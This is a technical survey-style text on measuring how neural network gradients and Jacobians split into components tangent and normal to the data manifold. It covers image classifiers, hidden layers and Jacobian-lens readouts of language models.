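An estimated subspace can outperform other subspaces without being tangent to the data manifold, so researchers can check the estimates by running the same estimator on data whose tangent spaces they know.

Mackey and colleagues did this with a small network that added numbers modulo 53 and reconstructed a list of eight numbers. Its 16-dimensional hidden state represented the addition on two circles and the list in a flat space. When a circle is centred at the origin, the vector to any point on it is perpendicular to the tangent at that point, so projecting the hidden state onto the correct tangent space should keep the list and remove the circles.

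Mackey and colleagues tried two estimators. The first found tangent directions among the network's inputs and carried them forward with the Jacobian. After projection onto the resulting tangent spaces, the network still reconstructed the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. The second, local PCA on the hidden states, was noisier because the neighbours came from different pieces of the manifold. They caution that the network was small and had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks separate, and that such separation is unlikely in a language model.

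A test of this kind rules out failure only under similar conditions, so test data for images should have roughly the same k, d, number of examples, curvature and noise as the real data. Images sampled from a decoder work well because researchers can estimate the tangent spaces from the images alone and then check the estimates against the decoder's Jacobian. They should also compute the network's split with both the estimated projection and the one from the Jacobian, because equal tilts can cause very different errors in the sensitivities.

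When the true tangent space is unknown, estimates from two methods can be compared. If the largest principal angle between them is 40°, at least one is 20° or more from the truth, because these angles obey the triangle inequality. Agreement rules out errors peculiar to one method, so it is the strongest evidence when the methods fail in different ways. Local PCA and the LEGO method of Kohli and colleagues both start from distances between neighbours, so sparse data can cause errors in both. Estimating the tangent space from the second derivatives of a learned log-density, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would be a more independent check on local PCA.

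In the language models that Mackey and colleagues studied, the two estimators sometimes disagreed badly. In OLMo-2, their overlap was about 0.05, on a scale where random subspaces score 0 and a space that contains the other scores 1. The tangent space from local PCA contained about 98% of the hidden state's squared length. Projecting onto it hardly changed the state, so the projected state would have given good results even if the directions weren't tangent. Mackey and colleagues suspect that their other estimate was poor for this model, but we can't tell from the disagreement alone which estimate was wrong.

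Finite steps can also test whether an estimated direction is tangent to the manifold. A step of length ε along a true tangent direction ends about κε²/2 from a manifold of curvature κ, so halving the step divides this distance by four. If the direction is tilted by θ, the distance is about ε sin θ for small steps, so halving the step only halves the distance. From (1, 0) on the unit circle, shortening a true tangent step from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the distance from 0.005 to about 0.001. With a 10° outward tilt, the distance falls only from 0.022 to 0.010. For real images, researchers need a separate model to estimate the distance, such as a denoising network that they did not use to find the tangent space.

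Researchers should also compare the actual change in the network's output with the change the Jacobian predicts. If the two agree for steps of a realistic length, the measured sensitivities hold beyond a tiny region around each image.

### Repeating the measurement

A result may also depend on one training run. When the tangent spaces come from an autoencoder, retraining only the classifier leaves the errors in those spaces unchanged, so researchers need to retrain the autoencoder too.

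Bordt and colleagues compared the input gradient with three other ways of scoring each pixel's importance, to see which scores lay closest to the tangent space. They repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, each time with a new autoencoder, labelling network, dataset and classifier. The ranking was the same in nine repetitions, but in the other, none of the alternatives did better than the gradient, so a single run could have given a different answer.

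Varying k guards against conclusions that depend on one cutoff. For local PCA, researchers can choose k using the variance rule, the largest drop between eigenvalues, or a method described by Binnie and colleagues that finds where the straight tail begins in a plot of the eigenvalues. These rules can give different values of k for the same images, and the range they span is reasonable to test. For each k, researchers should report the energy fraction, its chance value and both per-direction sensitivities, since a wrong k affects them differently.

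Researchers also need to vary the number of neighbours and the size of the dataset. Mackey and colleagues varied both, along with the share of variance they kept, and most of their results levelled off. But for the language model Qwen-2.5 7B, results based on the tangent part of the averaged Jacobian kept improving as they added data, so some of that part's poor performance may come from the estimate rather than the network. They chose their settings on the first 30 examples of each test and reported results only on the rest. This prevents researchers from picking, even unintentionally, the value of k that gives the most striking split.

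## What the split shows in trained image classifiers

Most direct measurements of the split in trained image classifiers come from two studies, from 2022 and 2023. Their networks are small by 2026 standards. The studies seem to disagree about whether an ordinary network is more sensitive along the manifold or off it, but one reported totals and the other compared steps of equal length, so we have to convert their results to common units before comparing them.

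### Generated digits

Bordt and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST32, their dataset of generated digits with exact 10-dimensional tangent spaces in a 1,024-dimensional input space. For each image, they projected the gradient of the predicted class's logit onto the tangent space and divided the projection's length by the gradient's length. The mean ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

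They also trained the same architecture adversarially, replacing each training image with a nearby one that the network performs worse on. They found each replacement by taking 100 gradient steps within a distance of 1, 4 or 8 from the original. Adversarial training raised the mean length fraction to 0.68.

Squaring 0.31 gives a tangent energy fraction of about 0.096, so roughly 90% of the standard network's squared sensitivity is normal. But that 90% is spread over 1,014 directions, and the rest over only 10. Per direction, the squared sensitivity is

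(0.096/10) / (0.904/1,014) ≈ 11

times higher along the manifold than off it, so a tangent step typically changes the logit about 3.3 times as much as a normal step of the same length. For the adversarially trained network, the energy fraction is about 0.46 and the squared ratio about 87, or 9.3 before squaring. Even in that network, the normal part supplies slightly more than half of the response to isotropic noise.

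These conversions are approximate because the mean of a squared quantity is the squared mean plus the variance. If the length fraction varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard network would have a mean energy fraction of 0.106 and a ratio of 12, and the adversarially trained network would have a ratio of 91. Corrections of this size don't affect the comparison.

Some of the normal part probably comes from the blank background. When Bordt and colleagues multiplied each entry of the standard network's gradient by its pixel's value, which sets the entries for black pixels to zero, the mean length fraction rose from 0.31 to 0.40. The multiplication also rescales the entries for pixels inside the digit, so the background may not account for the whole increase.

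Bordt and colleagues also showed 30 students the tangent and normal parts of gradients and related pixel scores. In 580 of 600 comparisons, the students judged the tangent part more structured, and they never chose the normal part. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random combination of tangent vectors looks structured, so this result reflects the properties of tangent spaces more than those of networks. The normal part still affects the network's output, even though it looks like noise to people.

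### How the fraction changes during training

Before training, the length fraction was at its chance value. It rose quickly during the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. This decline did not occur with adversarial training.

The early rise doesn't require meaningful labels. Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random labels for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and its gradients still became more aligned with the manifold than expected by chance. This is probably because updates to the first layer's weights are built from pieces of the training images, whatever the labels are, so the weights take on some of the images' structure.

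The later decline is harder to explain. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) suggests one possibility. If birds and insects overlap in the features that vary most, and only a low-variance feature separates them, the best classifier has to use that feature, but training converges much more slowly in its direction. A network would then learn from the high-variance directions first and become sensitive to the low-variance ones later, as it fits the remaining labels.

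This order would make the tangent fraction rise and then fall, but it is only a hypothesis for MNIST32. Those images lie exactly on their manifold, so any variance in a direction normal to the manifold at one image must come from curvature. According to the paper, a fully converged classifier should also be robust, but the digit network's gradients moved away from the manifold as its fit improved.

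### Enlarged digits

When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 × 256 pixels, the gradient's length fraction fell. They conjecture that, other things being equal, aligning gradients with the manifold becomes harder as √(k/d) decreases. This experiment does not isolate the effect of √(k/d), because they also replaced the small network with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier.

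A lower length fraction also doesn't imply lower sensitivity per tangent direction. The enlarged digits have 10 tangent directions and 65,526 normal ones. If the squared sensitivity per direction were still 11 times higher along the manifold than off it, the length fraction would be only 0.04. Any value between 0.04 and 0.31 would therefore mean a lower length fraction but a higher ratio per direction.

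### Regularized networks on CIFAR-10

A fraction can't show whether adversarial training weakens the normal response or strengthens the tangent one. For the digit network, the change from 0.31 to 0.68 could come from a 2.8-fold drop in sensitivity per normal direction, a 2.8-fold rise in sensitivity per tangent direction, or a combination of the two.

Srinivas and colleagues measured the two responses separately. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and used an autoencoder with 128 latent numbers to estimate the tangent spaces. They then projected random vectors onto the tangent or normal space, added steps of a fixed length to the images, and recorded how far the output moved. Their main experiments used three kinds of regularization, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds:

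- gradient norm regularization, which penalises the squared length of the input gradient
- randomized smoothing, here meaning training on images with added Gaussian noise
- adversarial training.

With little or no regularization, normal steps changed the output more than tangent steps did. As regularization got stronger, the response to normal steps fell steadily while the response to tangent steps at first stayed roughly constant, so tangent steps came to change the output more. At still higher strengths, the response to tangent steps also fell, and test accuracy dropped steeply. All three methods showed this pattern.

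The drop in accuracy supports their informal argument that fitting the labels conflicts only with reducing tangent sensitivity. They call the three ranges weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, after the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Novak and colleagues found that a small Jacobian norm correlates with good generalization. In this experiment, networks in both of the first two ranges were accurate even though their normal sensitivities differed, so the norm can change considerably without a comparable change in accuracy on clean images.

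The constant tangent response is less certain than the reversal, because Srinivas and colleagues define the network's output as the class probabilities, which depend on confidence. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), standard CIFAR-10 networks often have a confidence of at least 95%, while robust ones have 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly. With two classes, the probability changes by 0.048 times a small change in the logit difference at 95% confidence, and by 0.23 times that change at 65%. The tangent response of the probabilities could therefore stay constant even if the tangent sensitivity of the logits fell nearly fivefold. For small steps, this factor affects tangent and normal responses equally, so it can't cause the reversal.

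### Noise on a digit and on a letter

In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter A to each image of a handwritten digit, placing it at random above or below the digit. The letter gives no information about the class. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter.

A standard ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Srinivas and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradients of robust networks follow the signal manifold, which includes only variation that helps predict the class.

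However, both kinds of noise were almost entirely normal to the data manifold. The letter's shape never changes, so small changes to its pixels move the image off the manifold. The digit's part of the image has 784 pixels, and if digits have about 14 intrinsic dimensions, only about 2% of the noise there is tangent to the manifold. The experiment therefore mainly compares normal sensitivity in two parts of the image. It suggests that networks have more normal sensitivity where the class information is, and that adversarial training strengthens this pattern.

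### An apparent conflict on CIFAR-10

Bordt and colleagues also measured the split on CIFAR-10, using VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, and a 144-dimensional tangent space. For the images in their user study, the tangent part of the gradient averaged 0.27 of the gradient's full length, compared with 0.22 expected by chance. Squared sensitivity per direction was therefore about 1.6 times higher along the manifold than off it, so a tangent step changes the logit about 1.3 times as much as a normal step. In the lightly regularized networks of Srinivas and colleagues, normal steps had the larger effect.

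Both studies imply that the normal part makes up most of the total squared sensitivity. Its share is about 93% in the first. In the second, it would be 96% if normal and tangent steps had equal effects, and more if normal steps had the larger effect. The studies therefore disagree only about whether the ratio per direction is slightly above or below 1.

The 0.27 figure comes from only 15 images. But Bordt and colleagues also report that the gradient's mean fraction on CIFAR-10 is significantly above chance, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the conflict.

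**Step length.** In their supplement, Srinivas and colleagues give the size of each perturbation, tangent or normal, as its length. Their comparison is therefore per direction, like the ratio of 1.6, which rules out unequal steps as the simplest explanation. Without rescaling, the normal steps would be about 4.8 times as long as the tangent ones.

Srinivas and colleagues used finite steps, so their results can differ from what the gradient predicts. Curvature is an unlikely explanation for a difference, because it takes tangent steps off the manifold, which makes the responses to tangent and normal steps more alike. An effect that doesn't depend on the sign of the step is a better candidate. For example, if adding noise and subtracting it both make the network less confident, the gradient can be zero even though a finite step changes the output. Novak and colleagues found unusually small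 Jacobians near training images, so normal steps may also take the input into more sensitive regions.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. Bordt and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image raised the gradient's tangent fraction. Part of the normal gradient therefore cancels over a small neighbourhood, so the response to longer normal steps would be smaller than the gradient predicts.

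**Probabilities and logits.** When a network is confident, the softmax exaggerates large changes in the logits relative to small ones. If a two-class network's logits differ by 6, the more likely class has a probability of 0.998. Reducing the difference by 2 lowers that probability by 0.016, while reducing it by 4 lowers it by 0.117, more than seven times as much. This can widen a gap between tangent and normal responses, but it would not normally reverse their order. A reversal could come from a component shared by all the logits, which the softmax removes. If this component varies mostly along the manifold, the logit has a higher tangent fraction than the probabilities.

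Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on images that had passed through an autoencoder, but Srinivas and colleagues used the original photographs. A network trained on the originals can respond to fine detail that the autoencoder discards, and this response counts as off-manifold sensitivity.

Bordt and colleagues averaged a fraction, which weights every image equally. Srinivas and colleagues averaged the size of the response, which gives more weight to images whose outputs change easily, such as those near a decision boundary.

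The difference between the images seems the most likely cause, because it changes which features count as tangent and would shift the results in the observed direction. But the studies also used different networks and autoencoders, so we can't determine the cause from the published results. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on both kinds of image, then measure differences between logits using very small steps and the same estimated tangent spaces.

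### Later measurements on face classifiers

Few later papers measure the split directly. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, while studying attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face classifier. They estimated tangent spaces with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which represents a 64 × 64 colour image with 256 latent numbers.

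Two ordinarily trained classifiers, VGG16 and FaceNet, had mean length fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18, against 0.14 by chance. Peng and colleagues also trained networks to have higher fractions. The table gives their results and those of Bordt and colleagues in the same units, again converted by squaring the means. The last column is the ratio of squared sensitivity per tangent direction to squared sensitivity per normal direction.

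| Network and images | Length fraction | Chance value | Normal share of squared sensitivity | Squared ratio per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST32 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 90% | 11 |
| Same, adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.10 | 54% | 87 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 0.27 | 0.22 | 93% | 1.6 |
| VGG16, faces | 0.15 | 0.14 | 98% | 1.1 |
| FaceNet, faces | 0.18 | 0.14 | 97% | 1.5 |
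| FaceNet, trained for alignment | 0.41 | 0.14 | 84% | 9.3 |

The ratio is much higher for the standard digit network than for the standard networks on photographs. This difference may come at least partly from errors in the estimated tangent spaces, rather than from photograph classifiers being less sensitive along the manifold, because only the digits have exact tangent spaces. Random tilts and extra directions in an estimated tangent space both bring the ratio closer to 1. For example, if only 35 of the 144 estimated tangent directions on CIFAR-10 were really tangent, and the other 109 had the same sensitivity as normal directions, the true squared ratio would be about 3.5 instead of 1.6.

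Peng and colleagues also followed a VGG16 network as it trained on photographs of 1,000 people. Its length fraction stayed fairly steady while its accuracy changed, whereas the digit network's fraction rose and then fell. However, the first saved version of the VGG16 network may come from after an early rise.

They also measured a ResNet-18 on 224 × 224 pixel faces, using tangent spaces from an image generator with 512 latent variables. The length fractions were only slightly above the chance value of 0.058. These measurements are harder to compare with the others because they used the gradient of the classification loss on synthetic faces produced during an attack.

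### The cost of training for alignment

Peng and colleagues raised the tangent fraction by adding a reward for it to the usual training loss. As FaceNet's fraction rose from 0.18 to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41, its test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.9%, 93.8% and 91.8%. VGG16 and a 152-layer network showed the same trade-off.

This doesn't show that a high tangent fraction must reduce accuracy, since outputs on the manifold don't determine normal sensitivity. The estimated manifold may leave out facial details that help identify people, in which case the reward would discourage the network from using them.

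Another problem with the reward is that, to save computation, Peng and colleagues applied it to the sum of the gradients of all the logits instead of averaging the fractions of the separate gradients. The fraction for the sum can be higher than the average, although the inequality they use to justify this shortcut implies that it can't. For example, if the first axis is tangent to the manifold, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a length fraction of 0.71, but their sum, (2, 0), has a fraction of 1. A network could therefore get a high reward while its separate gradients still had large normal parts.

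### Larger photographs and clean-looking gradients

For ImageNet photographs, the evidence from Srinivas and colleagues is indirect. They compared classifiers' gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a measure of how similar two images look to people, and didn't measure tangent and normal responses. The gradients became more similar to the score as robustness increased. In 64 × 64 versions of the photographs, the similarity fell when the networks became excessively robust and lost accuracy.

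This similarity can't replace a measurement of the split, because at low noise levels the score near the manifold is mostly normal.

Later work sometimes interprets the result more strongly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks as a source of gradients aligned with the manifold. It describes Srinivas and colleagues as showing that gradients must lie approximately in the tangent space if a network is more robust off the manifold than on it. This is true if robustness is measured by the total response to noise and the difference is large, but not if it is measured by the response to steps of equal length.

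An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values. If the data manifold has 1,000 tangent directions there, a tangent step would need about 12 times the effect of a normal step of the same size for tangent directions to account for even half of the squared gradient.

Adversarial training can also produce clean-looking gradients for a reason unrelated to the manifold. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) studies a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with attacks that change each pixel by at most ε. For a small ε, the worst such attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. Training against these attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, which tends to push many entries close to zero. The resulting gradient map is sparse and easier to interpret, whether or not the gradient lies in the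 tangent space.

This explanation applies less directly to the digit network's increase from 0.31 to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues limited the attack's total length instead of the change in each pixel. The corresponding penalty is on the gradient's length, and this penalty doesn't favour sparse gradients.

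## Splitting the Jacobians of hidden layers

The split also works inside a network. Each hidden layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the later layers compute the output from them. The Jacobian J of this computation is taken with respect to the layer's d activations instead of the image's pixels. The manifold is now the set of activations that real inputs produce, and J splits into the response to steps along this set and the response to steps away from it.

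If the data manifold has k dimensions, the set of activations has at most k, because the earlier layers can't create new ways for the data to vary. Widening a layer should therefore mostly add normal directions. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini varied the width of an image classifier 256-fold and found that the estimated dimension of the activations grew only slowly with width.

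### The span of the activations and the tangent space

Some studies of hidden layers use "manifold" to mean the linear span of the activations, the smallest flat subspace through the origin that contains them all. The span is the same at every data point, unlike the tangent space, which usually varies. Every tangent space lies inside the span, so the share of the Jacobian's squared norm in the span is at least as large as the tangent energy fraction. For data on the unit circle, the span is the whole plane, so the function 4x₁ + 3x₂ has 100% of its squared gradient norm in the span, but 36% in the tangent space at (1, 0).

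Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found such a difference in a network that learned to control a simulated running robot. They approximated its last-layer activations with global PCA and with local PCA on each point's 64 nearest neighbours. The global error rose sharply when they cut the number of components from five to four, and the local error rose sharply when they cut it from four to three. The activations therefore lie close to a curved, roughly four-dimensional manifold in a five-dimensional flat space, and about one direction in that space is normal to the manifold at each point.

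### Why training adds past activations to the Jacobian

Kang and colleagues explain why a trained network's Jacobian should lie largely in the span of the activations. Let x be the layer's activations, W the next layer's weight matrix and s = Wx. By the chain rule, J = J′W, where J′ is the Jacobian from s to the output. A step of gradient descent on one example changes W by −ηδxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to s. Every row of this change is a multiple of x. If the initial weights are W₀, then after many steps

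J = J′W₀ − η Σ (J′δᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

Each row of J is therefore a combination of past activations, plus what remains of the initial weights W₀. Any response to steps perpendicular to all past activations comes from W₀ alone, as in a linear model trained on data from a flat subspace.

Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) had made the same argument in *How to guess a gradient*, noting that it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and small initial weights. In their fully connected networks, the leading principal components of the activations consistently captured the gradient better than random subspaces did. This gave a modest advantage in guessing gradients. In a six-layer network, guesses built from random mixtures of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.025 with the true gradient, compared with 0.016 for isotropic noise.

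This argument applies to the span, not to the tangent space at each point. Each update changes the weights in the direction of an activation x. This direction is tangent to the manifold if the activations lie on rays from the origin, but normal to it if they lie on a circle around the origin. Training can therefore change the response to normal steps within the span. Kang and colleagues describe the response to steps off the manifold as essentially undefined and driven by the random initial weights, but that is true of steps out of the span, not of every step off the manifold.

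### Measurements on CIFAR-10

To test the argument, Kang and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. They applied PCA to each layer's activations before, during and after training, and measured how much of the Jacobian's variance the leading components explained. The Jacobian became more aligned with these components over the 100 training epochs.

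However, it took substantially more components to explain a given share of the Jacobian's variance than the same share of the activations' variance. Kang and colleagues give two reasons. The Jacobian contains activations from throughout training, while the PCA used only current ones. The later layers also change how much each component matters, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can strongly affect the output.

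For example, suppose two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the output depends equally on both after each is divided by its standard deviation. The gradient is then proportional to (1, 10). The first direction accounts for 99% of the activations' variance but 1% of the squared gradient.

These measurements show that training moves the Jacobian towards the span's leading directions. They don't give a tangent energy fraction, which would require a separate tangent space at each point. Kang and colleagues list their reliance on PCA as a limitation and suggest using nonlinear models of the manifold instead.

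### Recovering a gradient from noise

Kang and colleagues asked how a brain could learn without backpropagation, which requires sending error signals backwards through the same connections. One alternative is to add noise to a layer and correlate it with the resulting changes in the output. If one output has gradient g with respect to that layer, a small noise vector u changes the output by about gᵀu. Multiplying this change by u and averaging over q noise vectors, or probes, gives an estimate of g.

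With isotropic noise, the average estimate points along g, but each estimate has a large random error because the noise covers all d directions. Noise restricted to a k-dimensional subspace has a smaller error, but it can only recover Pg, where P here is the projection onto that subspace. For noise with unit variance in each direction, the expected squared error is (d + 1)‖g‖²/q in the isotropic case and (k + 1)‖Pg‖²/q in the restricted case. The expected squared cosine between the estimate and g is then approximately

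isotropic: q/(q + d + 1), restricted: aq/(q + k + 1),

where a = ‖Pg‖²/‖g‖² is the fraction of the gradient's squared length in the subspace.

The fully connected hidden layer had 1,024 units, and Kang and colleagues restricted its noise to 128 principal components. If a = 0.5, the squared cosine with 100 probes is 0.09 for isotropic noise and 0.22 for restricted noise. With 10,000 probes, it is 0.91 for isotropic noise but 0.49 for restricted noise, which can't recover the half of the gradient's squared norm that lies outside the 128 components. Isotropic noise overtakes restricted noise at about 770 probes.

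When there are few probes, restricted noise is better if a is greater than k/d, the chance baseline for the energy fraction.

On CIFAR-10, networks that learned from restricted noise were substantially more accurate than those that learned from isotropic noise, and nearly as accurate as those trained with backpropagation. Restricting the noise to any small subspace would reduce the random error, so Kang and colleagues also ran a control in a recurrent network, perturbing its weights instead of its activations. Perturbations from the subspace of the network's activations worked better than those from a fixed random subspace of the same dimension, so the advantage there depended on the choice of directions as well as their number.

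A gradient can also lie mostly in a few directions unrelated to the data manifold. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) took directions from the next layer's weights instead of the activations. In layers of 128 and 512 units, about ten of these directions captured most of the gradient. Limiting the noise used to estimate the gradient to ten directions gave a training accuracy of 32.4%, slightly higher than the 31.1% from using all the directions the weights allowed. Limiting it to one direction reduced accuracy to 27.5%.

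### Carrying tangent spaces forward

Mackey and colleagues estimated a separate tangent space at each point in the hidden layers of language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position, and the updated vector is called a hidden state.

One of their methods carries tangent directions forward from the embeddings. If t is tangent to the manifold of inputs and A is the Jacobian from the inputs to a hidden layer, the chain rule implies that At is tangent to the manifold of hidden states. To apply this at a given token:

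1. Take the token and the 15 before it, and use local PCA on the 128 nearest neighbours of each one's embedding to find directions of variation.
2. Multiply these directions by the Jacobians from the embeddings to the hidden state.
3. Keep enough leading singular directions of the result to account for 99% of its squared norm.

The alternative is to apply local PCA directly to hidden states. Mackey and colleagues used the 128 nearest neighbours from 1,000 text passages. These neighbours are states the model actually produces, so they can reveal shapes that appear only in the middle layers, such as a circle of the days of the week. But finding close neighbours in a high-dimensional space takes a very large collection of text. Carrying directions forward requires only the prompt and the model's weights, but the directions describe hypothetical changes because no real tokens lie between one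 embedding and the next.

For the language models, Mackey and colleagues mainly used carried-forward tangents, because these had been more accurate than local PCA on the small network that added numbers and reconstructed a list. To find that network's true subspaces, they set one kind of input to zero and varied the other. The addition took up four dimensions of the hidden state, two for each of its circles, and the list took up eight. The carried-forward tangent spaces matched these subspaces almost perfectly, even when started from only four neighbours of each embedding.

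### The averaged Jacobian of a language model

Mackey and colleagues then split a Jacobian that researchers use to read a language model's hidden states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute the Jacobian from a hidden state to the final-layer states at the same and later token positions, and average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by this average, normalising the result and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

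They average Jacobians across prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general tendency to produce a word with the way the model is using the concept in that prompt. The lens can reveal intermediate content that the model doesn't write down. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

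Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if the hidden states had a Gaussian distribution over all d dimensions, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the final states. This doesn't hold for hidden states on a lower-dimensional manifold, where the outputs don't determine the average's component normal to the manifold.

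A network's outputs on the data manifold determine the tangent part of its Jacobian. Mackey and colleagues derive a formula for this part from the outputs, the density of the data and the manifold's curvature. If the data cover the unit circle evenly, the formula reduces to the average of f(x)xᵀ. For f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂, this average is (2, 1.5), half of the full gradient (4, 3).

### The tangent part gives worse readouts

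Mackey and colleagues expected the tangent part to supply most of the readout. In an earlier test on Qwen-2.5 7B, they had projected each hidden state onto its own tangent space before applying the full averaged Jacobian. This improved the expected word's average median rank from 462 to 137. Projecting onto the normal space instead worsened it to 9,609.

They then split the Jacobians themselves, averaging JP and J(I − P) separately. Each of the 371 test items had an expected word, such as the intermediate step in a two-step factual inference, an intermediate result in arithmetic, or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The table gives the median rank of the expected word over all items, where lower is better.

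| Model | Full averaged Jacobian | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 84 | 46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 125 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 5 | 34 | 6 |

The normal part did better than the tangent part in all three models, and in OLMo and LLaMA it nearly matched the full average. The result was less uniform across tasks. On OLMo, the normal part was better in all six groups of items, but on Qwen the tangent part was better in three. One of these was arithmetic, where the tangent part's median rank was 7, compared with 269 for the normal part and 35 for the full average.

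### Cancellation in the average

Mackey and colleagues attribute much of this result to cancellation. The tangent space changes direction from point to point, so tangent responses that are large at every point can have a small average.

The unit circle gives an extreme example. The function 2x₁x₂ + (|x|² − 1)x₁ equals sin 2θ on the circle, where θ is the angle. Its tangent derivative has a root-mean-square size of √2, but the tangent parts of the function's gradient point in different directions around the circle and average to zero. The normal parts average to (1, 0), so they account for the entire averaged gradient. This average comes from the function's second term, which is zero everywhere on the circle.

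To measure cancellation, Mackey and colleagues divide the squared norm of the average Jacobian by the average squared norm. This ratio, which they call coherence, is 1 if every Jacobian is the same and 0 if they cancel completely. Relative coherence is the coherence of the tangent part divided by that of the full Jacobian. The table shows relative coherence for two layers of each model, along with the percentage of the full Jacobian's squared norm that is in the tangent part, before and after averaging.

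| Model and layer | k/d | Tangent part before averaging | Tangent part after averaging | Relative coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 12 | 14% | 16% | 14% | 0.88 |
| Qwen, 24 | 9% | 22% | 2.7% | 0.13 |
| OLMo, 12 | 9% | 14% | 9% | 0.69 |
| OLMo, 24 | 4% | 5% | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| LLaMA, 12 | 14% | 25% | 12% | 0.50 |
| LLaMA, 24 | 8% | 9% | 1.1% | 0.13 |

In layer 24 of Qwen, the tangent part has 22% of the squared norm of the individual Jacobians, more than twice its share of the directions. After averaging, the squared norm of the tangent part is only 2.7% of that of the full average Jacobian. Most of the successful readouts came from layer 20 onwards, where cancellation in Qwen and LLaMA is strong.

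Results without averaging also fit this account. When Mackey and colleagues used the exact Jacobian at each test point, the tangent part gave better readouts than the normal part in all three models. The average median ranks for the tangent and normal parts were 616 and 2,970 for Qwen, 590 and 871 for OLMo, and 369 and 572 for LLaMA. However, much more of a hidden state lies in its own tangent space than chance would predict, which gives the tangent part an advantage at that point whatever the Jacobian is.

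### How much cancellation explains

Some cancellation would occur even if the tangent spaces had no relation to the Jacobians. If the tangent spaces pointed in random directions, the average of P would be k/d times the identity, so the average of JP would be k/d times the average of J. Projection would then multiply the squared norm of the average Jacobian by (k/d)² and the average squared norm by k/d, so the relative coherence would be k/d. The measured values in layer 24 are not far above k/d for Qwen (0.13 compared with 0.09) and LLaMA (0.13 compared with 0.08).

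Random cancellation of this kind would not by itself make the readouts worse, because it multiplies the averaged Jacobian by a constant, which the lens removes when it normalises its result. Cancellation changes a readout only if it removes some directions more than others, or leaves an average so small that sampling error distorts it.

With a relative coherence of 0.13, the tangent average needs at least about eight times as many independent samples as the full average to reach the same relative error. But Mackey and colleagues used the same 2,000 passages for the full average and both of its parts. The resulting sampling error may be why the tangent readouts on Qwen kept improving as they added text.

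OLMo fits the account less well. It has the least cancellation of the three models in layer 24, but the largest gap between the tangent and normal readouts. Mackey and colleagues suspect that their carried-forward tangent spaces are poor estimates for this model. If so, the gap may be weak evidence about its true tangent part.

The coherence figures measure how much of the tangent part's norm disappears, but not whether the missing directions would have helped to identify the expected words. One test would be to average only over hidden states with similar tangent spaces, which should reduce cancellation, and see whether the tangent readouts improve. Repeating the split with random subspaces of the same dimension would show how much of the loss comes from using a small subspace that changes from point to point.

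Yan and colleagues found that a few position pairs contribute most of the Jacobians' squared norm, and that averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the full lens. Selecting positions the same way could reduce cancellation in the tangent part, or it could increase that part's sampling error by leaving fewer Jacobians to average.
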